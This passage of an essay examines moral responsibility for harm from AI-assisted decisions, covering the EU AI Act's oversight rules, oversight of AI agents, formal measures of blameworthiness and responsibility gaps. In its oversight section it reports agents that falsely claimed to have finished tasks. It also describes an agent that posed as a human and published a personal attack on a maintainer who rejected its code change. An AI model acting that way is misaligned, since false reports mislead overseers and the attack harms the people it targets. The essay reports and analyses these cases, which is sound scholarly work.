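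A system can follow some of a person's reasons and ignore others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish immediate reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from long-range ones, such as a plan to get home safely. In their example, Lucy wants to drive, so her automated car hands over control. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes control back. The car follows an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a longer-range one. A similar rule could help the doctor. Her immediate reason for clicking "accept" is that the next patient is waiting, but her long-range reason for using the system is to treat people safely. An interface that prompted her about a three-month-old kidney result before she could accept would be slower but serve her better.

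But long-range reasons are not always more important. A hospital's plan to stay within its annual budget should not outweigh the immediate needs of a patient who has stopped breathing. The rule has to rank reasons by importance as well as by how long-range they are, and such a ranking may not exist.

Kozlovski's point that reasons often leave several options open is therefore also an objection to the tracking condition, because tracking such reasons does not determine a single output. When soldiers mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions, for example, some commanders negotiated with them and others punished them harshly. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, but they cannot be measured in a common unit. A system could give each reason a number and calculate the best response, but the numbers would imply a precision that the reasons lack. Considering only good reasons does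 not solve this, because good reasons conflict too. Designers could also set moral limits on where a system may operate and what it may consider, but the same conflicts can arise within those limits.

The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to build a system that always finds the right answer, but it matters much less for blame. Kozlovski accepts that, for accountability, it may be enough to ensure that a decision does not rest on clearly bad reasons. There may be no uniquely right answer to how many cases of nerve damage are worth accepting to prevent one recurrence of cancer, but there is no good reason to give a dose that the system calculated from misread units. A doctor who could have recognised and stopped that dose had the kind of control that matters for blame.

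### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties. Article 14 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

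- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that deployers, such as the hospital, must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

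Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14's list. The override and the stop button provide causal power, and the requirements about understanding provide epistemic access. Fitting intentions have no direct counterpart, because the law deals with conduct. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 lists an understanding of the system's output but not of its input. This omission matters because if an agent correctly calculates a dose from three-month-old kidney results, a doctor can interpret the output perfectly and still give an overdose. Being aware of over-reliance won't help her much either if she has only a minute to decide. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision, although the "support" that Article 26 requires arguably includes enough time to check.

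Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act became law in 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will apply the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Annex III includes recruitment, so the earlier date applies to a hiring system like Herbert's. The later date probably applies to the dosing system, as a medical device.

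The amendment also weakened a duty that affects epistemic access. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now requires them only to take measures that support this. A hospital could therefore meet its legal duties and still leave a doctor without the knowledge she needs to catch an overdose. But the delay does not excuse hospitals morally, because a hospital that gives a doctor an override that does not work is already wronging both her and her patients.

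### Oversight of AI agents

An override is useful only if someone has a chance to use it. In the example from Baum and colleagues, the head of a research group has an AI agent that turned down meetings. The agent also answers her messages and arranges her diary, and she has no chance to override most of what it does. At 40 items an hour, it would handle 1,600 in a working week, and approving each one would take her over 13 hours even at 30 seconds apiece. She would lose much of the benefit of delegating the work.

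Baum and colleagues therefore shift much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes what they call a "normative agenda", which contains four kinds of instruction. For the secretary agent they might be:

- purposes: answer routine messages and keep her diary manageable
- limits of authority: decline meetings if necessary, but never promise money
- values to weigh: supervising students matters more than talking to journalists
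- escalation points: ask her before refusing the same student twice

Many of these instructions come from her duties to her students as their supervisor and her duties of confidentiality as a university employee. A human secretary would learn much of this on the job and could ask about the rest. Nobody can count on an AI agent to do the same, so she has to state these duties explicitly.

The head of the group will not think of everything in advance, so she later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it. There is a good reason each time, but after half a dozen times confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed. She may realise only then that she wants a stricter rule than the university's.

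How she inspects the agent's work also matters. If 20 of the 1,600 items in a week are requests from students, a random sample of 80 will contain about one, which is not enough to show how the agent treats students. She could read all 20 in a few minutes. Organising the inspection around the people and duties she most needs to protect is better than sampling at random.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. Each could explain why a student lost her supervision:

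| Failure | What went wrong | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The head of the group never wrote that students have priority | The head of the group |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software did not turn it into something the agent could follow | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent had a usable instruction and refused the students anyway | The developer |
| Inspection | The refusals were in the log, but nobody read it | The head of the group, or the developer if the log was unusable |

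If none of these things went wrong and the student still suffered, Baum and colleagues would hold the head of the group answerable for it, though not at fault. They call this strict moral answerability.

These failures may be hard to tell apart in practice. If she wrote "be considerate towards students" and the agent sent very polite refusals, she could have been clearer, but a human secretary would have understood what she meant. The more a developer advertises that its agent understands ordinary instructions, the less reasonable it is to blame the user for not being more explicit.

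One objection is that this approach creates an illusion of control. A written agenda and a file of inspection reports look like oversight even if nobody reads the reports and the agent ignores the agenda. Baum and colleagues accept that organisations could keep up the appearance of oversight without exercising it, which they call "oversight theatre". They say their requirements make it easier to recognise but do not prevent it. The tracking condition suggests a practical test. The head of the group could tell the agent to accept, for one week, every request from a student. If the refusals continue, her instructions are not controlling how it treats students.

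She should also not rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who tried to make working agents fail and recorded eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not. An inspection based on the agent's reports would miss such failures, so it must use independent records, such as her calendar and sent messages. Baum and colleagues conclude that if agents for high-risk uses cannot yet meet the requirements for effective oversight, people should wait before using them.

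This conclusion is demanding, but it makes sense for an agent that adjusts a chemotherapy infusion overnight. The doctor could set a maximum rate, have the agent alert the ward if the patient's kidney function worsens, and read the pump's records in the morning. Reading the records will help the next patient but may come too late for this one, whose safety depends on the maximum rate and on somebody answering the alert. If nobody on the ward is free at night, the alert is a pseudo-option, and the doctor should choose a maximum that is safe without the alert or not start the agent at all.

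## Formal definitions of degrees of responsibility

Knowledge, foresight and control all come in degrees, and so does blame. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to express these degrees in formulas, partly so that AI systems could one day use the formulas when choosing what to do. A formula can show which numbers one would need to know and expose conflicts between ideas about blame that seem compatible when stated in words, but it cannot settle whether the doctor in the chemotherapy case deserves blame.

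### Causal models

Most of these formulas start from a causal model, a set of variables and equations that describe how some variables depend on others. A simple model of the chemotherapy case has three variables: whether the system recommends too high a dose, whether the doctor recalculates it, and whether the patient gets too high a dose. If recalculating always exposes an error, these variables are connected by one equation, in which the patient gets too high a dose if the system recommends one and the doctor does not recalculate it.

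We can work out what would have happened if she had recalculated by setting that variable to "yes" and leaving the system's recommendation unchanged. The overdose would not have occurred, so her failure to recalculate was a cause of it.

This test goes wrong when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have thrown his rock if she had not. The bottle would have broken anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed. Billy did not throw, so we can hold that fixed and ask what would have happened if neither had thrown. The bottle would have survived, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

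A definition of responsibility also needs an epistemic clause, which excuses people who could not have foreseen the outcome, like the hotel guest in Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) who causes a short circuit by turning on a light. The definition in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) has no such clause. Under it, someone is responsible for a bad outcome if, given what others had already done, she could have guaranteed a good one whatever others did next. A doctor would therefore be responsible for every overdose she approves, even if nobody could have discovered the error, because she could always have refused.

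A person who meets the epistemic clause but not the causal one is not responsible for the outcome. Suppose two snipers fire at the same man, and the faster bullet makes him collapse so that the slower one misses. The slower sniper fully expected to kill him and deserves blame for trying, but he did not cause the death.

### The blame for not checking

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. They compare what a person did with each alternative she had, and ask how much less likely the harm would have been. They then apply a discount if the alternative would have cost her more:

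degree of blameworthiness = (*p* − *q*) × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *p* is the probability of harm given what she did, *q* is its probability under the alternative, and *c* is the extra cost of the alternative. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less costs matter. An alternative that would not have lowered the risk gives a degree of zero. If an alternative costs less than what she did, the degree it gives is not reduced for cost. Her overall degree is the highest that any alternative gives.

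The discount is for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Without the discount, Bob's degree of blameworthiness would be 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame him.

Suppose that the doctor faces a 1% risk of an overdose if she accepts a recommendation unchecked, and a 0.2% risk if she spends three minutes recalculating it. With costs in minutes and *N* set at 30, the calculation is:

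- 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008
- (30 − 3) / 30 = 0.9
- 0.008 × 0.9 = 0.0072

This looks far too low for someone who has injured a patient. One reason is that the formula measures the difference she could have expected to make beforehand. An equally careless colleague whose patient happened to escape harm gets the same number, and the injury enters only through the causal clause. Another is that the calculation covers only one signature. If she signs 200 recommendations in a year and never checks, there is an 87% chance that at least one overdose gets through, compared with 33% if she always checks. Her degree of blameworthiness for "at least one overdose this year" is therefore 0.54 before any discount. Her conduct is the same in both calculations, so the numbers are useful only for comparing people when the act and outcome are described in the same way.

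Now suppose that she could also have asked a pharmacist, which takes 15 minutes and lowers the risk to 0.05%:

| Alternative | Remaining risk | Cost | Degree if *N* = 30 | Degree if *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the dose | 0.2% | 3 minutes | 0.0072 | 0.0079 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 0.05% | 15 minutes | 0.0048 | 0.0090 |

Her degree of blame comes from failing to recalculate if *N* is 30, and from failing to call the pharmacist if *N* is 300. The choice of *N* therefore affects both what she should have done and how much blame she gets for not doing it.

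### Whose beliefs and whose costs

The 1% and 0.2% figures come from the hospital's tests. If the doctor was certain that the software never made mistakes, by her own beliefs checking would have achieved nothing, so her degree of blameworthiness is zero.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not want ignorance to excuse people so easily. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with a heart condition, honestly believing it to be harmless because he was too lazy to read a warning about such patients. The patient dies. They would use the probabilities the doctor should have had if he had read the warning. That is sensible, but it requires first deciding what he should have known, and so whether his ignorance was culpable. The formula cannot help with that decision because the answer is one of its inputs.

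The costs raise a similar problem, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure them by the person's own preferences and count effort and emotional strain as well as time. Taken literally, this lets bad attitudes reduce blame. A doctor who hates arithmetic is blamed less for not recalculating than one who doesn't mind it. A recruiter who would find it distressing to work with Black women is blamed less for rejecting April than one who wouldn't.

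One could count only the costs that a decent person would care about, but someone would have to decide which those are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of cost variables depends partly on who builds the model, and that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. The injured man would presumably want a large *N*, and a hospital short of staff would want a small one. Choosing *N*, like choosing the developer's limit of ten cases of nerve damage per recurrence, involves a judgment about how much trouble people should take to protect someone else, even though *N* looks like a technical setting.

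### Making harm likely and causing it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula depends on how likely a person made the harm. Braham and van Hees (2012), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, focus instead on how likely she made it that she would be its cause. As Beckers restates their view, she is responsible only if her action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and she believed that an alternative action was less likely to cause it. Braham and van Hees call this chance to avoid being the cause "avoidance potential".

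Their condition works well for two snipers whose bullets pierce a man's heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved him, but each shot was enough to kill him, and each sniper could have avoided causing the death by not firing.

Beckers uses another example to show that the two approaches can conflict. A bomb has two switches and explodes if either is on. The second of two assassins thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. The second assassin turns on his own, which makes the explosion certain. The first leaves his switch off, and the bomb explodes.

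The wiring makes this case unusual. If both switches are on, the bomb explodes through a detonator that depends only on the first switch, so the second assassin is not a cause. If only the first switch is on, another detonator also fires, and it works only because the second switch is off. Leaving the second switch off then counts as a cause under all the definitions of causation that Beckers considers. The second assassin's options are:

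| What he does | Chance of an explosion | Chance that he causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns his switch on | 100% | 40% |
| Leaves it off | 60% | 60% |

Turning the switch on was the option less likely to make him the cause, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. But he is responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach because he raised the risk of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

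Beckers thinks that he is clearly responsible, and that verdict is much more plausible. It matters a great deal to people near the bomb whether it goes off, and hardly at all whose switch sets it off. A rule that cleared him would favour people who care more about not causing the harm themselves than about whether anyone gets hurt. A defender of Braham and van Hees could deny that leaving a switch off can cause an explosion. He would then have no chance of being the cause if he left his switch off, so he would be responsible under their condition too. This reply deals with the example, but not with the objection that they give too much weight to a person's own part in the harm.

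Looking only at the risk of harm has its own problem. Suppose that ten marksmen in a firing squad fire together, each of them certain that the others will shoot. None of them makes the death any more likely, so none is responsible by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test. Beckers finds this unacceptable and combines the two ideas. A person is responsible for an outcome if:

1. her action caused it, and
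2. she believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made her less likely to be its cause.

The same problem could arise in a hospital where either of two doctors can authorise a dose. Suppose both authorise a dose they know to be dangerous, each certain that the other will do so anyway. Both are responsible under Beckers's definition, but under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's each could be excused because the other was going to authorise the dose regardless.

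Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of harm plus *α* times the increase in the probability of causing it. The second increase counts as zero if it is negative. The second assassin's degree is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For each marksman, the first increase is zero and the second is 1, so his degree is *α*. Beckers does not give *α* a value, so the definition establishes that the marksmen are responsible but does not determine how responsible they are.

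Beckers's definition of responsibility leaves out the costs of the alternatives. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and as a precondition for it. A doctor who gives a toxic drug because every other option is worse can be responsible for the side effects without having done anything wrong.

### The human share of a joint decision

Formulas designed for one person can give strange results for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine many fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each one justifiably expected the others to overfish, he could have changed little by fishing less, and his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. As a group they could have prevented the collapse, so the group's degree is close to 1. A hundred hospitals whose AI agents each order a little too much of a scarce drug would be in the same position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open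 how to divide the group's blame among its members.

For one person working with one system, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of the human share. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If *Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the system's output, then:

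human share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone sees the system's output, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once they have seen it. Suppose the dosing system recommends the full dose for half the patients and a reduced dose for the rest, and the doctor follows it 90% of the time in both groups. The denominator is 1 bit and the numerator is about 0.47 bits, so her share is 47%. If she follows it 99% of the time, her share is 8%.

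Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. They assume an ideally rational operator who knows how good the system is. Her share of responsibility falls below 20% if the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good, even though she always makes the final decision. Her share rises again if her priorities differ greatly from the designers', because she then has reason to rely less on the system.

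Having a human in the loop does not guarantee human responsibility. Douer and Meyer distinguish the duties that come with an operator's role from her actual influence on outcomes. A large gap between the two could reveal, before any accident, that a job is likely to become a moral crumple zone. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which the calculated share of responsibility predicted both people's actual contribution and how responsible they felt.

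However, the formula is a poor measure of blame, because it measures how far a doctor's decisions depart from what one could predict from the system's output, and that departure is not what makes her responsible. A doctor who ignored the system and tossed a coin for each patient would have a share of 100%. The share would be zero for a doctor who recalculated every dose, found no errors all year and accepted every recommendation, even though she would have stopped an overdose.

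Other ways of dividing a joint result have similar problems. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted mathematics, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless one specifies what it measures, such as time or amount of text. The contributions may also depend on each other, as when a person's reformulation of a problem makes an AI system's step possible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a full record of who contributed what cannot determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

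Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, sort individual errors instead of calculating a share. They consider arrangements in which an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. For each error, they ask whether the person would have made it too if she had decided alone. They tested this on chest X-rays for pneumonia:

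| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the person alone would have made it too | 2 | The person |
| Not flagged, but the person alone would have made it too | 83 | The AI system and whoever designed the flagging |
| Not flagged, and the person alone would have avoided it | 73 | The AI system and whoever designed the flagging |

The person is responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors. That seems right for the 73 she would have avoided, because the system never showed her those X-rays. She would also have got the other 83 wrong, but Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the designer responsible for them because a responsible system should always consider asking for help. It seems better to criticise him for a careless design than to blame him for errors that a better design would not have prevented.

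The 2 flagged errors show a different weakness, which is that the account has no condition about what the person knew or could have foreseen. She gets the blame simply because she made the final decision, even if the X-rays would have misled any competent radiologist. The experiment couldn't have tested such a condition, because the "person" was a second, stronger image classifier, which cannot be careless, tired or too trusting.

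### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of humans and AI agents there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility at all. They set four requirements, or axioms, for dividing it into shares:

- Attributability: only those whose actions made a causal difference to the outcome can have a share. (The name is confusing, because this axiom concerns causes and has nothing to do with values.)
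- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can exceed the probability with which she could have predicted the outcome, given what she did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both humans and AI agents. For example, a diagnostic system informs a treatment system, a doctor reviews the treatment, and her corrections go back to the diagnostic system. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They derive that the loop has some outcomes that nobody in it can predict with a probability above 1 − *A*, where *A* is the lowest autonomy score in the loop.

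Only the members of the loop cause these outcomes, so only they can have shares. If there are *k* members, their shares add up to at most *k* × (1 − *A*), which is less than 1 whenever the autonomy *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. For a loop of three, this threshold is about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, each of the three can have a share of at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better audits would not close this gap unless they made the agents less autonomous.

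In Tibebu and Shemtaga's clinical example, *A* is 0.175. Each member's limit is 0.825 and the three limits add up to 2.475, so they conclude that a legitimate division exists. But two of the three members are AI systems. If only people can be responsible, the doctor is the only candidate and her share cannot exceed 0.825, so completeness fails even at this low value of *A*.

The foreseeability bound is hard to accept even without AI. Under it, a person who drops a brick from a bridge with a 5% chance of hitting a car could bear at most 5% of the responsibility if it hit one. If a doctor, a hospital and a developer each knew of a 1% risk of an overdose, their shares could total at most 3%, however simple the software was. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate division exists below the threshold assumes that the parties' probabilities add up to at least 100%, which is false for rare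 harms like this one. Foreseeability makes more sense as a yes-or-no condition, met if a person could foresee a sufficiently general kind of harm, than as a limit on her share.

The derivation of the limit 1 − *A* is also doubtful. It relies on how little each member can know about what the agents will do, but a common outcome, like the hospital's yearly overdoses, can be predictable even without that knowledge.

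A critic would probably reject completeness first, because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. The two snipers who fired at the same moment can both be fully responsible for the death, and neither is less guilty because the other also fired. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by pointing to legal rules that make each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. But if two defendants are each fully liable, their shares add up to 2. Tibebu and Shemtaga also show that requiring a lower total only moves the threshold, but the critic objects to requiring any total. Completeness is much more plausible for compensation, because the patient's losses are a definite sum and he bears whatever nobody else pays.

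## When no one seems to meet the conditions

Suppose the dosing system in the chemotherapy case adjusts each dose to the patient's genes, which no standard formula does. The developer tested it on the records of 50,000 patients and the hospital on 2,000 of its own, but none of those patients had this man's rare combination of genes. The doctor checked the dose and found it was in the usual range. The dose would have been safe for almost anyone else, but it leaves him with lasting nerve damage. The doctor did not know that the dose was too high and had no reason to change it. The hospital and the developer knew that a few patients might react badly, but not which ones, and they had tested the system as much as anyone could reasonably expect.

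The man's injury resulted from people's decisions, yet nobody seems to be to blame for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap if someone should still be responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories let us attribute to people and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) defines it more narrowly, as a case in which a system's autonomy is the reason nobody can fairly be blamed for what it did. The reason matters because a new drug tested on the same patients could also have injured the man, and few people think that drugs create responsibility gaps.

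### The case for a real gap

Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create responsibility gaps because nobody can predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons, which Königs quotes at length, explains why such a gap would be a serious wrong. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians. If an autonomous weapon kills people and nobody is responsible, using it is unjust. He thinks respect for our enemies requires, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for killing them, and that without this "we treat our enemy like vermin".

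Königs replies that an army can obey the usual rules of war whether or not anyone is responsible for each death. It can attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means. Königs also argues that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, saving even one life would matter more than sending a respectful message. The army could also show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or observing a minute's silence.

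The point about lives is strong, but monuments are a poor substitute. A father whose daughter died in a drone strike would want to know why the drone mistook her for a target, and he would not learn that from a monument. But someone could owe him an explanation without being to blame. Da Silva notes that some scholars avoid the gap for weapons by holding commanders responsible because of their role, but that in other cases nobody has such a role. One example is a self-driving car that makes an error its developers could not reasonably have predicted.

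Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one gap out of four:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient |
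| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, or the ability or motivation to fulfil it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps in culpability weaken people's incentive to be careful, make victims less likely to receive compensation, and leave moral feelings without a proper target. They think the problem predates learning machines. Large companies and bureaucracies already spread decisions over so many people that no one was clearly to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI makes this worse because it is opaque and unpredictable, which gives more people a valid excuse.

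The list is useful, but in most of these examples someone meets the conditions for some kind of responsibility. The doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis can still be asked to explain it, and engineers who ignore safety are at fault. The man with the rare genes fits only the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could reply that the gaps reinforce one another, since engineers who do not see safety as their job will build systems whose failures nobody can explain. They would probably be right, but in that case the engineers are to blame.

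### Tigard's denial

Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. According to Bleher and Braun's summary of his view in *Diffused responsibility* (2022), people routinely attribute responsibility in complicated situations and to unusual subjects, and responsibility takes several forms. We hold pet owners responsible for the damage their animals do, even if the owners had no direct control over the animal and could not have foreseen the harm. It is not obvious why we could not also attribute responsibility for harm caused by AI systems.

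The pet example works for some forms of responsibility but not for others. If a dog that has never shown any aggression bites a child while on its lead, the owner should apologise and probably pay the doctor's bill, but few people would think less of her. People would think less of her if the dog had bitten someone before. The example therefore shows that a person who lacked control and foresight can still have a duty to answer for the harm and make amends, but it doesn't show that she can be blamed. That may satisfy Tigard, who counts all these practices as responsibility, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the man with the rare genes is owed someone to blame.

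### Whether a gap would matter

Königs does not deny that gaps exist, but he thinks they are hard to find and would do little damage. In his example, an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict. She sends it out without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Königs concludes that a gap can occur only where nobody was careless or malicious. Anyone who believes in gaps therefore has to describe conduct that involves no carelessness and would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. He thinks nobody has done so.

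He answers the worry about incentives in the same way. A machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness, so a developer that skips its tests can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished. That prospect encourages people to take care.

This answer assumes that other people can distinguish a careless developer from an unlucky one. If one in five serious overdoses resulted from skipped tests and the rest from bad luck, and no investigation could tell which were which, a careless developer would deserve blame but would rarely receive it. A developer that knew this would have less reason to pay for tests. The incentive can therefore fail even if there is no gap in Königs's sense.

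Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs contradicts himself. Champagne thinks that calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it is bad, just as calling something a calamity does. Königs anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he writes that if gaps are problematic by definition, his claim would be that there are none. He may therefore have to change his wording, but the objection does not show that the man's injury involves any wrong beyond the injury itself.

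Champagne also argues that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous robot will decide, so Königs cannot ask engineers to foresee and limit the harm. He compares such a robot to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys that choose their own direction. He doubts that we could hold a police officer responsible for where those bullets go. But an officer who knowingly fired them in a crowded street would be as much to blame as someone who drops bricks onto a busy motorway. Champagne comes close to accepting this when he recommends keeping such robots off the streets or holding the people who release them responsible.

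### Gaps in knowledge and misplaced control

If carelessness can go undetected, the practical difficulty may be that someone is to blame but is hard to find. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human is to blame. They argue that there are no such cases. Some harms are accidents, for which no blame is fitting, however terrible they are. For others, someone is indirectly to blame because of an earlier choice. On this view, the man with the rare genes is the victim of an accident. The developer would be indirectly to blame if it had seen signs of trouble in such patients and released the system anyway.

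Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which arises when a machine controls something important without being able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, as such control requires. A control gap is dangerous before anything goes wrong, and they propose a duty to close it until the risk is acceptable. They list four ways to do so: turning the machine into a moral agent, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two new ones. An epistemic responsibility gap occurs when it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and a control misalignment occurs when control lies in the wrong place.

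An incident with an AI agent illustrates the epistemic kind. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had its own blog and social media account and passed for a human coding specialist, and its operator remained unidentified for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. The operator could have prevented the attack, but the maintainer did not know whom to ask.

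Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, whatever anyone tries within them, because nobody is available who can explain what happened, accept judgement and face the consequences. For example, an agent that starts further agents lengthens the chain faster than anyone can trace it. But they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible again. A rule that every agent must carry its operator's name would probably have been enough in the matplotlib case, so the problem there seems to be one of identification that someone chose not to solve.

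Harm caused by many small faults is harder for Veluwenkamp and Hindriks to explain. They mention corporate wrongdoing that results from lapses too slight to warrant blame. Suppose eight people at the developer and the hospital each cut a minor corner that would normally earn a mild rebuke, and together these lapses kill a patient. The death was not simply bad luck, and no single earlier decision explains it. Eight mild rebukes also seem too little for a death, which is the kind of mismatch Da Silva describes.

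They could reply that blame should fit what each person did and need not add up to the size of the harm. This seems right about each of the eight, but it will not reassure the patient's family, who may reasonably ask why the organisation let eight people cut corners. If its managers tolerated this, they are to blame for something more serious.

### Answerable without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, agrees that AI raises a problem about responsibility but thinks it is the opposite of a gap. In his view, AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are answerable for the same harm. The claim depends on what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is strictly morally answerable for a harm if:

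1. she caused it or contributed to it, and
2. she had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

She need not have done anything wrong. In Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. He caused the death, and like every driver he had a duty to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore demand an answer from him, and he owes them one. He can simply say that he did his best, that he failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know he was careful.

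David Shoemaker, who treats answerability as a matter of the quality of a person's judgement, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about how he judges. Kiener's argument that he is answerable runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons persist when we fail to do what they favour. In an example that draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.
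2. The driver met his duty to take care, but his precautions did not achieve their aim.
3. He therefore has a reason to do the next best thing.
4. Dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be callous, and would harm the parents further by showing them disrespect.
5. Answering to the parents avoids this, so it is at least part of the next best thing.

Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. The step from the parent to the driver is the most doubtful. The parent did not do what there was reason to do, but the driver did everything his duty required, so one could argue that none of that duty remains. On that view, he should speak to the parents out of kindness. But a passenger in the lorry should also be kind, and the parents could hardly resent the passenger's silence as they would the driver's. Kiener's account explains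 this difference better than kindness does.

He then considers Carol, an engineer who helped build a self-driving car, and Dan, who owns and operates it. Neither is at fault, but the car crashes:

| How the crash came about | Who is answerable |
|---|---|
| Carol's software and Dan's settings each sped the car up enough to crash it | Both |
| A glitch in Dan's settings sped it up, and Carol's faulty backup would have done so otherwise | Dan |
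| Carol's software sped up in a brief gap in the fog, and Dan's new tyres gripped poorly | Both, although neither factor alone would have caused a crash |

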